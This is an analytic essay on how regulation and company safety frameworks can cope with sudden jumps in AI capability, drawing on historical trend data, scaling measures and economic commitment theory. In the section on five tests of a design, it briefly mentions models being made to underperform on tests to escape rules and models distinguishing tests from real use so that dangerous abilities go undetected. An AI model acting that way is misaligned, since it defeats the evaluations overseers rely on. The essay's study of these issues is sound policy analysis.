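# Designing institutions that survive discontinuous jumps in AI capability

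## What a capability jump is and how four kinds of rule try to cope with one

A capability jump is progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that is far larger or faster than the earlier trend implied. It can leave rules applying too late or to the wrong systems, because the governments and companies that write them have to assume something about how fast AI will improve. A law that requires a review every five years makes sense only if five years is soon enough. A limit set as a test score works only if the score rises gradually and someone notices before it reaches the limit.

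Four kinds of rule are meant to cope with capability jumps. Adaptive regulation includes, from the start, monitoring and a set procedure for revising its rules as evidence arrives. A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A trigger-based policy sets out a response in advance that takes effect only if a specified condition, the trigger, is met. The fourth kind comes from AI companies, many of which publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on testing for and managing severe risks from their most capable models. Most of these frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt.

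### Three kinds of jump

A level jump is a sudden step in a measured ability, and its size is expressed in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts, a research group that looked for such steps in the history of technology, describes the calculation in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It divides the gain since the last measurement by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. They took five, so the jump is 95 years. The group's page on artificial general intelligence, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, reports a smaller level jump in chess programs in 2007, worth a little over five years of earlier progress.

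Careful rule-makers set a warning level below the dangerous level. The gap between the two, called the safety buffer, is meant to leave time to respond. A large jump of this kind passes both levels between one measurement and the next, so the buffer provides no such time.

A rate change is a lasting increase in the speed of progress, with no single step. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the error measure. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A rate change ruins timetables because much more progress happens between two reviews than before. Nobody has changed the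 rule, and there was no single day on which to raise the alarm.

It is hard to tell a rate change from a level jump while it is happening. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the forum user gw, offers another reading of the same OpenAI figures, in which the company failed for two years to scale up pretraining (the first, general stage of training), then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research in a few months. If so, the steep stretch is a level jump spread over half a year, and a slower pace should return. We can only find out from later models. AI Impacts deals with this ambiguity in its own data by keeping the old trend after one surprising point and usually starting a new one after two in a row. Waiting like this is sensible for a historian, but a regulator who does it may act too late. A rate change and a level jump can also happen together. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities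 Accelerated?* (2026), models that reason step by step before answering brought both a one-off jump and a faster trend.

An unforecast capability is an ability that no rule or test had named before it appeared. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives a parallel from an older technology. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Such a jump can't be measured in years of earlier progress, because a quantity that starts from zero has no earlier rate to divide by. AI Impacts treats these cases separately for that reason, since the first scooter of a new brand would otherwise count as infinitely many years of progress. The problem for a rule is more basic, because nobody is measuring the new ability, and it can be dangerous without crossing any existing threshold.

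### The pacing problem

Law struggles to keep up even with steady technological progress, a gap legal scholars call the pacing problem. It has two sources. One is that statutes reflect what was known when they were passed. The Delaney Clause of 1958 barred from American food any additive found to cause cancer in animals. Later science suggested that at least half of all chemicals could do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the clause until 1996. The other source is slow procedure. When a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged abuse of its market power in 2001, the conduct was six years old and the software in question was already obsolete. Winter and Bullock add two difficulties particular to AI. The makers of a system may not know at first what it can do, and a government needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers.

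Slow lawmaking has advantages, since people can plan around stable rules and a rule written early may lock in a mistake. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed. All four designs are meant to ease this dilemma by settling part of the decision early and leaving the rest until later.

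### The working parts

We can describe any of these rules by answering six questions: what do officials or company staff watch, what level triggers a response, what is that response, who decides, what is the timetable, and what happens by default if nobody decides anything?

The indicator is whatever is being monitored, and it is often a proxy for what matters. A compute threshold, for instance, is a trigger set by the amount of computation used to train a model. It is attractive because developers can calculate that amount before the model exists, but it tracks ability only loosely. In *A Moving Target*, an essay on AI policy, Leicht argues that such thresholds became much less effective once developers found that models improved when given more computation while answering.

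The designs also differ in what they settle beforehand. A trigger-based policy commits those who adopt it to a later action that they may then be tempted to avoid. A capability threshold does the same, at least on paper, usually through an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes this as a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with delay if they are not. A sunset clause, by contrast, commits the legislature only to a date.

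Adaptive regulation commits an agency to a procedure, and the term should be read strictly. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, count a programme as planned adaptation only if the agency has promised in advance to reopen the rule and someone is systematically gathering new facts for the review. An agency that rewrites rules without new evidence doesn't qualify, nor does one that studies its old rules but never changes them. *Evidence-First Regulation*, a paper on rule-making under deep uncertainty, proposes a gentler form of adaptive regulation, with scheduled reviews that don't oblige anyone to revise anything.

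### One rule, written four ways

An invented case shows the differences. Suppose a government fears that AI models will soon break into computer networks without expert help. A public laboratory keeps 100 practice networks for testing. The best model today gets into 10 of them, the count has been rising by five a year, and experts think that 60 would be dangerous. The country could write its rule in any of these forms:

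| | Adaptive regulation | Sunset clause | Trigger-based policy | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Test results, attack reports, new research | The calendar | The laboratory's count | The company's own run of the same test |
| Level that counts | None fixed; the agency judges | The law's third anniversary | 40 networks | 40 networks |
| Response | The agency rewrites its security standard for AI models | A ban on selling models "designed for attack" ends | Only vetted security firms may use the model | The company withholds the model until safeguards are ready |
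| Who decides | The agency, after public comment | The legislature | Nobody, once the laboratory reports the count | The company's executives |
| Clock | A review every two years | Three years | Seven days from the laboratory's report | A test before each release |
| Default | The old standard stays | The ban ends | No limit below 40; restriction from 40 up | The model stays unreleased, unless the company rewrites its policy |

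Now suppose next year's model gets into 70 networks. The gain of 60 would have taken twelve years at the old rate but came in one, so this is a level jump of eleven years. The agency's next review may be two years off. The ban still applies to what it covers. The trigger and the capability threshold both produce a response, but the buffer between 40 and 60 provided no warning, so whether the response comes in time depends on when the model was tested. A company that tests before release can still hold the model back, but a public laboratory that tests only products already on sale will report the result after customers have the model.

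In a rate change, by contrast, the count might climb by 35 a year instead of five. Going from 40 to 60 would then take about seven months instead of four years, leaving only those months to build the safeguards. The agency's two-year cycle would span a rise of 70 networks instead of ten. The ban may lapse during the climb unless the approaching expiry date prompts the legislature to reconsider it, which is the best argument for having such a date.

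In the case of the unforecast capability, the count stays at 10. The new model is no better at breaking into networks, but it can telephone an employee in a colleague's voice and persuade them to reveal a password. Neither the trigger nor the capability threshold has any effect, because the laboratory and the company are both still counting networks. Whether the ban applies depends on how a court interprets "designed for attack". The agency has the best chance of the four of coping, if attack reports reach it and it is willing to reopen the standard before the two years are up.

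### Five tests of a design

The example suggests what to ask of any rule that has to survive a jump.

1. Does someone notice in time? A trigger is worth no more than the measurement behind it, and measurement is getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say as much of the abilities that bear on AI research, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so that a dangerous ability could escape detection before release.

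2. Does the response come in time? An early warning is no use to an agency that has no staff or legal power to act on it, or to a company that has not yet built the safeguards it promised.

3. Does the rule cover what nobody forecast? Broad wording helps, at the price of uncertainty about what the rule requires. A research institute takes this line in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which urges regulators to interpret the European Union's AI law by its purpose so that incidents its drafters did not picture still get reported.

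4. Does it hold under commercial and political pressure? Leicht sees a trap for trigger-based policy here. If the condition is vague, say the verdict of an expert panel, companies cannot tell what the law demands of them. If it is precise, developers can train models towards the test, or have them underperform on it to stay outside the rule. Legislators, for their part, get little credit for a law that does nothing on the day it passes. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper that recommends adaptive regulation as the normal approach to new technology, treats circumvention and backlash as risks to plan for from the outset.

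5. Can the authorities undo the response if the alarm was false? Some alarms will be. If gw is right about OpenAI's figures, a government that had tightened its rules permanently in response would have answered a lasting speed-up that was not there.

The fourth and fifth tests conflict. If executives or ministers can easily reverse a response to a false alarm, they can also easily reverse a warranted response that proves expensive. But a design that makes reversal difficult will sometimes hold people to a mistake. Much of the disagreement about the four designs is over which error to risk.

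### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has run a controlled trial of these designs, so the evidence comes from several incomplete sources. Trend data can show how large past jumps were, but researchers often look specifically for jumps, and AI Impacts says its own cases are probably heavily skewed towards them. Theory can prove when binding oneself is better than waiting, given assumptions about costs and knowledge that may not hold for AI. The histories of nuclear energy, gene splicing and cloning contain decisions made under real uncertainty, but there are few such cases and each differs from AI in ways that matter. Statutes and agency files record whether promised reviews took place, mostly in fields where the technology changed slowly. Stock exchanges, unemployment schemes and export controls on computers have used automatic triggers for years, generally with indicators far easier to measure than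 an AI model's capabilities.

Evidence from AI itself is more relevant, but there is less of it. Company frameworks show what firms have promised, which is a poor guide to what they will do when keeping a promise goes against their interests. Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of research was met in November 2026, which tested such a promise, but this is a single case, and the company both wrote the rule and judged its own compliance. Government action since 2023 shows how officials behave under pressure, though most of it is too recent for anyone to know how it will turn out. Exercises can test a proposed rule against a jump that has not happened yet, but the players lose nothing if they get it wrong.

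## Trend data: how often jumps happen and how much warning they give

AI's record is short, so researchers have looked at older technologies to learn how often progress jumps. From about 2015 to 2019, several people at AI Impacts searched the history of ships, bridges, explosives, telegraphs and many other technologies for level jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends.

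### Ten large jumps in older technologies

The researchers mostly studied trends they suspected contained jumps, and they asked the public for more. Discover magazine reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. They measured each jump in years of progress on the earlier trend, which they extended as a straight line or an exponential curve, and counted any jump of more than a hundred years as large. Grace used personal judgment to decide whether a jump was robust, meaning that it lay clearly outside any plausible reading of the trend.

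Ten events were robust jumps worth more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Another five were robust but worth only ten to a hundred years, and 48 more were worth at least ten years but appeared in records so noisy or patchy that they may mean little. The study's main page still listed the same totals at its last update in March 2021 (AI Impacts, 2015).

Explosives can be rated by how much TNT would do the same job. Over about a thousand years, the highest rating rose from 0.5 to 2, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. If the old trend was exponential, the rating was doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 would then take about eleven doublings, or 5,600 years, close to the 6,000 that Grace (2015) had estimated. If the trend was linear, rising by 1.5 every thousand years, nuclear weapons arrived three million years early.

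The steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, is a less dramatic example of the same difficulty. The researchers had no full record of the largest ships, so they compared it with British warships. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warship size had been growing at an accelerating rate, closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. A regulator who wants a trigger for "a jump of more than five years" therefore has to specify which curve the jump is measured against.

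The choice of what to measure matters just as much. According to a forum digest of the study, *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*, the first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, reduced the time needed to send a short message by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

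About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point, and the average rate was roughly one per thousand years of a trend. Grace treats the share as an upper bound at best, because of how the group picked its trends. Both figures are also hard to apply to AI, because the study counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress at the previous pace. In explosives, a century of progress at that pace was a gain of about 15%, but in AI a jump worth a single year could overtake a law with a two-year review. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jump.

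Trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. If AI is similar, a trigger tied to one narrow test will be exposed to more jumps than one tied to a broad index. Fifteen trends also changed pace sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a regulator who sees a jump in level should bring the next review forward, because more fast progress is probably coming.

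A few of the ten jumps gave warning to anyone tracking the right measure. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour but could cover only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone plotting how far aeroplanes could fly would have seen this coming, even though crossing times gave no sign of it beforehand. By contrast, physicists did not realise that nuclear weapons were possible until it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale.

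### Do AI abilities appear abruptly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. This was an alarming idea for regulators, because models could score zero on a test for years and then pass it.

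Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps looked sudden largely because of how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, its expected score is p¹⁰, which is 0.1% at p = 0.5, 11% at 0.8 and 60% at 0.95. As p rises steadily, the score stays near zero at first and then climbs sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong symbols, the sharp rise became a smooth one.

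That did not fully settle the question. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), plotted test scores against how well each model predicted text. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, then rose, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about most cases, their result is only conditionally reassuring for rule-makers. An attack on a computer network usually has to work from start to finish, so the all-or-nothing score may track the harm most closely. The underlying smooth measure provides a warning only if someone is tracking it and knows roughly how many steps the harmful task takes.

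Newer measures have a similar problem. METR's time horizon is the time people need for software tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A steep rise from three minutes to 30 would look like a jump in ability even if ability had improved only slightly.

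### Two measures and two speed-ups

The newest evidence of a rate change comes from figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra and Denain calculated from them that error had begun falling seven times faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that this error measure tracks how well a model compresses text, which is equivalent to predicting it. OpenAI's chief scientist released the figures to support a shared limit on how far developers push the measure.

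A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came i-th, then over N tokens of unseen text

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives token-prediction scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Lower scores are better. If the scores use natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

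Cotra and Denain date the break to February 2026. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The ratio of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio is also high in large part because earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's account of a company catching up. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had never stopped falling. Mowshowitz also relays two technical concerns, a change in how the models split text into tokens and a small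 sample of test code, but doubts that the whole shape is an artefact.

A larger problem is that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight models (those anyone can download) with the same loss, scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%). Pachocki concedes the point. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists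 it among four problems that Pachocki raises, along with the difficulty of comparing different laboratories' figures.

The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on one scale. Epoch AI puts o3 (April 2025) at 147, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) at nearly 159, a gain of about 13 points a year. The uncertainty range for a single model can be six points wide, which is more than five months of progress at that rate, so one new score isn't enough to detect a smaller jump.

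The forum user nostalgebraist argued in late 2026, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that each leading laboratory had sped up once. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason before answering, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Someone following only the best model in the world would have seen the first change but could easily have missed the second, because Anthropic spent part of its faster period catching up. On this reading, Anthropic's speed-up may come from adopting the reasoning method later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead attributes most of the current acceleration to AI doing the research.

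The two measures show progress speeding up at different times. In 2024 the index steepened while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but METR researchers quoted by Techkoll saw no matching break in Epoch's index or in METR's own. They tentatively suggest that some models also make better use of a long output, which raises test scores without changing the loss. Some tests show neither speed-up. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. A trigger tied to the loss or the index alone would have missed one of the two speed-ups.

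### How forecasters fared

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with models possibly reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

Early progress was also slower than *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) predicted. Its scenario had AI taking over AI research in 2027, which the writers thought was the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised that estimate to about 75%.

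Then the same forecasters, who work as the AI Futures Project and regularly publish revisions, began to underestimate the pace of progress. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 16 August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had not changed much. Twelve weeks later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replaced those dates. All of the forecasters now expected AI able to replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They had inferred from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even their most aggressive model had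 given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

We should be a little careful about calling this a failed forecast, because the outcome is also an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and three times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, the forecasters worked full-time and had a detailed model and fresh data. A legislature that had used their August estimate to set its review dates would have had reason to reconsider those dates before winter.

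### Using a trend to write a rule

Part of the delay in spotting a rate change comes from having too few data points. METR's first time-horizon study found a doubling every seven months and noted that the pace since 2024 might be nearer three to five, but it had only six data points for the faster figure. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, reports that new models confirmed the speed-up, with a doubling about every three and a half months. The rest of the delay arises because companies hold the data. OpenAI's loss turned downwards in February 2026, and the public learned of it in late November. A law requiring companies to report such figures could remove most of those nine months, but confirming the trend would still mean waiting for later models.

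Trend data are also better evidence of how fast AI capability is growing than of its current level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At one doubling every three and a half months, that is about four months of progress. A trigger set at a horizon of 40 hours, for example, could therefore take effect about four months early or late. A clause that shortened the review cycle whenever the doubling time fell would depend on a more reliable estimate.

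Neither kind of clause helps with a capability that nobody forecast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate of fall, a model at 0.76 would reach the top of that range in less than five months. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A regulator could therefore estimate the month when new abilities will appear and still have no test for them.

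## Theory: when binding oneself in advance beats deciding later

Economists have shown that a well-informed government with good intentions can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by binding itself beforehand. A legislature may therefore do better to write its response to a capability jump in advance, even though it would know more about the jump if it waited.

### Why the best plan stops looking best

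*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody built houses. Suppose that living there is worth 5 to the owners, a levee costs 10, and a flood without a levee would do 30 of damage. Once the houses stand, the government will build the levee because it costs less than the damage it prevents. The owners foresee this and build, so society pays 10 for a benefit of 5. If people believed that the government would never build a levee, they would live elsewhere and nobody would lose anything. But announcing "no levee" is not enough, because the government's reason for refusing disappears once the houses are there.

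Economists call this time inconsistency. In the general version there are two periods. Let S measure how well society does, π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, and x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period. People choose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a government looking for the best π₂ solves

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan drawn up at the start has one more term on the left:

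(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of the expected policy on what people did earlier. In the flood plain example, it covers the houses that people don't build because of the policy they expect. A government that decides later leaves this effect out of its calculation. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the government weighs the whole future at every step.

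AI companies can put a government in the same position. Safeguards are expensive and take months to build, so a company will start on them early only if it expects to lose something by waiting. Once the company has spent billions on a finished model and customers are waiting, banning the release is costly and comes too late to make the company start earlier. Officials will be tempted to allow the release, and a company that foresees this has less reason to prepare.

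Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government breaks them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations", such as a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect. For AI, the emergency exception matters more than the delay. Officials will probably call a capability jump an emergency, so whoever can declare one keeps most of the discretion that the delay was meant to remove.

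A capability threshold in a company's own policy is weaker still, because the company can rewrite it. The promise to pause earns goodwill when the company makes it, but costs nothing until a model meets the threshold. Suppose a rewrite would cost the company $500 million in lost trust. It will keep its promise if a pause costs $100 million, but rewrite the policy if a pause costs $3 billion. The promise matters most after a large jump, but the new model is then likely to be unusually valuable, which makes a pause more expensive and a rewrite more likely.

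Some companies have left their safety commitments loose enough that they could continue development without rewriting them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies, and none scored above 50% for a commitment to stop development when safeguards fall short. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement.

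### Pausing while a rival does not

Competition makes such a promise harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose a speed of development between zero and full. Safety advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

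Whether the firms race or keep a safe pace depends on the effective hazard, the constant level of risk that would be as bad for a racing firm as the changing risk it actually faces. The firms cannot sustain a safe pace together if this hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not stable, because a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two limits, both racing and keeping a safe pace are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

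In one worked case, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Two firms that start level with safety each get 0.40 times their starting profits if both keep pace with safety, and about 0.345 times if both race. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 times its starting profits if it slows down and its rival never does. That is less than 2% below what it would get by racing, but the difference is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race. Anthropic appealed to similar reasoning about competitors when it dropped its unilateral promises.

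A conditional promise works better. Each firm promises to keep the safe pace as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other breaks away. In the middle range this threat is credible, but only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Companies keep new models in-house before releasing them, so a firm can speed up in secret. If the lag before release is L, the firm gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. With g at one half, six months of secrecy give it a lead of three months of full-speed progress. If the lag is too long, pacing is unsustainable in the middle range, so Fudenberg and Koh see a benefit in outside evaluators who track internal models.

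A law can supply the commitment that neither firm can make alone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a similar trap between a company that builds a general model and another that adapts it, and shows that both would sometimes pay to have a regulator bind them. But in some cases a weak rule leads the builder of the general model to cut its safety spending to the legal minimum, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been with no rule.

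### What waiting is worth

The main argument for deciding later is that information has value, and anyone who commits to a costly, irreversible decision gives up the ability to wait for it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies this idea to companies adopting AI, cites the standard result that a positive expected return is generally not enough to justify an irreversible investment. Arrow and Fisher made a related point about the environment in 1974. According to *Metis AI* (2026), they called the benefit of keeping the ability to change course "quasi-option value".

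Suppose a feared capability has a one-half chance of being dangerous. A safety rule would avert 30 of harm if it is, but costs 10 that cannot be recovered. Adopting the rule now is worth ½ × 30 − 10 = 5 on average. If a year of testing will settle whether the capability is dangerous, a government that waits spends the 10 only if it needs the rule, so waiting is worth ½ × (30 − 10) = 10. But if there is a chance q that a dangerous capability does its harm before the year is out, waiting is worth only 10(1 − q), and adopting the rule now is better when q is above one half.

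The choice therefore depends on whether knowledge or danger arrives sooner. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a fast-approaching tipping point favour early action. The prospect of a level jump raises q, which also favours acting early.

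*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning that deciding later is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act, a limited loss and a meaningful choice when the time comes. A government with no power to hold back a model and no staff able to judge one has no such option, and waiting only delays its response.

A trigger offers some of the advantages of both binding in advance and deciding later, because the government binds itself now but pays for the response only if the condition is met. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that a regulator would want to keep even without being bound to it. In their model, the regulator learns about a technology as it grows and as time passes, and nobody can reverse the growth. The company is more eager for risky expansion than society is.

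Koh and Sanguanmoo's answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which moves as the regulator learns. The cap sits where the regulator would choose to stop on current evidence, so the regulator gains nothing by going back on it. A company that stays below the cap can still halt if bad news arrives, which also benefits the public. They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result whatever extra information the company has, and that it is the only such rule the regulator would want to keep. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) had already proved a similar worst-case result for quotas that adapt to the regulator's beliefs.

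This supports adaptive regulation by showing that a flexible rule need not be weak. But in the model, a single company chooses exactly how far to advance and never exceeds the cap. A real company may exceed it by accident if its AI system turns out to be more capable than expected.

### Rules, standards and who fills in the details

Legislators who decide to act in advance must still choose how much to spell out. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a judge decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992) compares their costs in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually cost more to write because someone has to work out their content beforehand. Standards cost more to use because each person, and later each judge, has to work it out again. If a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, and a standard costs 10 to write and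 10 per case, the rule becomes cheaper after ten cases. People are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily find out what it requires before they act.

If a court gives a standard for the most advanced AI its content only after a disaster, it is too late to prevent that disaster. If the company applies the standard itself, it decides what is acceptable while a finished model awaits release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, want limits on risk fixed beforehand partly to prevent this kind of motivated reasoning. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise advises agreeing on a threshold while designing a test rather than while arguing over the results. The argument for standards is that they take less effort to draft. Koessler and colleagues point out that much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions, such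 as whether to start a large training run or release a model. With so few cases, each unlike the last, the effort of drafting detailed rules may be wasted.

Institutions can mix the two approaches. A compute threshold is close to a pure rule, while a capability threshold requires tests and some judgment. A risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage, addresses what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter, capability as the main basis for decisions, and risk estimates to help set the capability threshold. Since compute tracks capability only loosely, a regulator shouldn't limit testing to models above the compute threshold.

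### Naming who decides

None of these thresholds covers a capability that nobody forecast. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes how Hart, working with Sanford Grossman and later with John Moore, approached the same problem in business contracts by asking who has the right to decide matters the contract leaves out.

Hart's example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list in the contract. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract lets the mine supply it. The mine's owner can charge a lot for better coal, because bringing in coal from elsewhere would cost the plant too much. The plant's owners could not have named ash in advance, but they could have expected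 a problem of this kind and bought the mine so that they could decide which coal it supplied.

Because an AI company owns its model, it decides whatever the law leaves open. If the model can imitate voices well enough to trick people into revealing their passwords, the company can legally keep selling it until someone with the power to intervene does so. A legislature that didn't foresee voice imitation can still give an agency the right to hold back a model while it investigates, and a few proposals for waiting periods would allow time for this.

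Control can also shift when a stated condition occurs. In a model by Aghion and Bolton that Hart discusses, a firm's manager keeps control in good times and the investor takes over in bad ones. Kaplan and Strömberg found such terms in real start-up contracts, where an investor might gain control of the board if earnings fell below a set level, even if the manager had broken no promise. An AI law could similarly move a decision from the company to a public body when test scores leap or a serious incident occurs, without prescribing the response.

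The drawback of this is that a mine manager who needs permission to carry out an idea, and must share the gains, has less reason to think of one. AI developers may react in the same way. The right to decide is also worth little when only one person knows how to run the asset. Hart notes that an indispensable manager could still demand a huge pay rise after the plant had bought the mine. A regulator that depends on a company's engineers to explain the model is in a similarly weak position.

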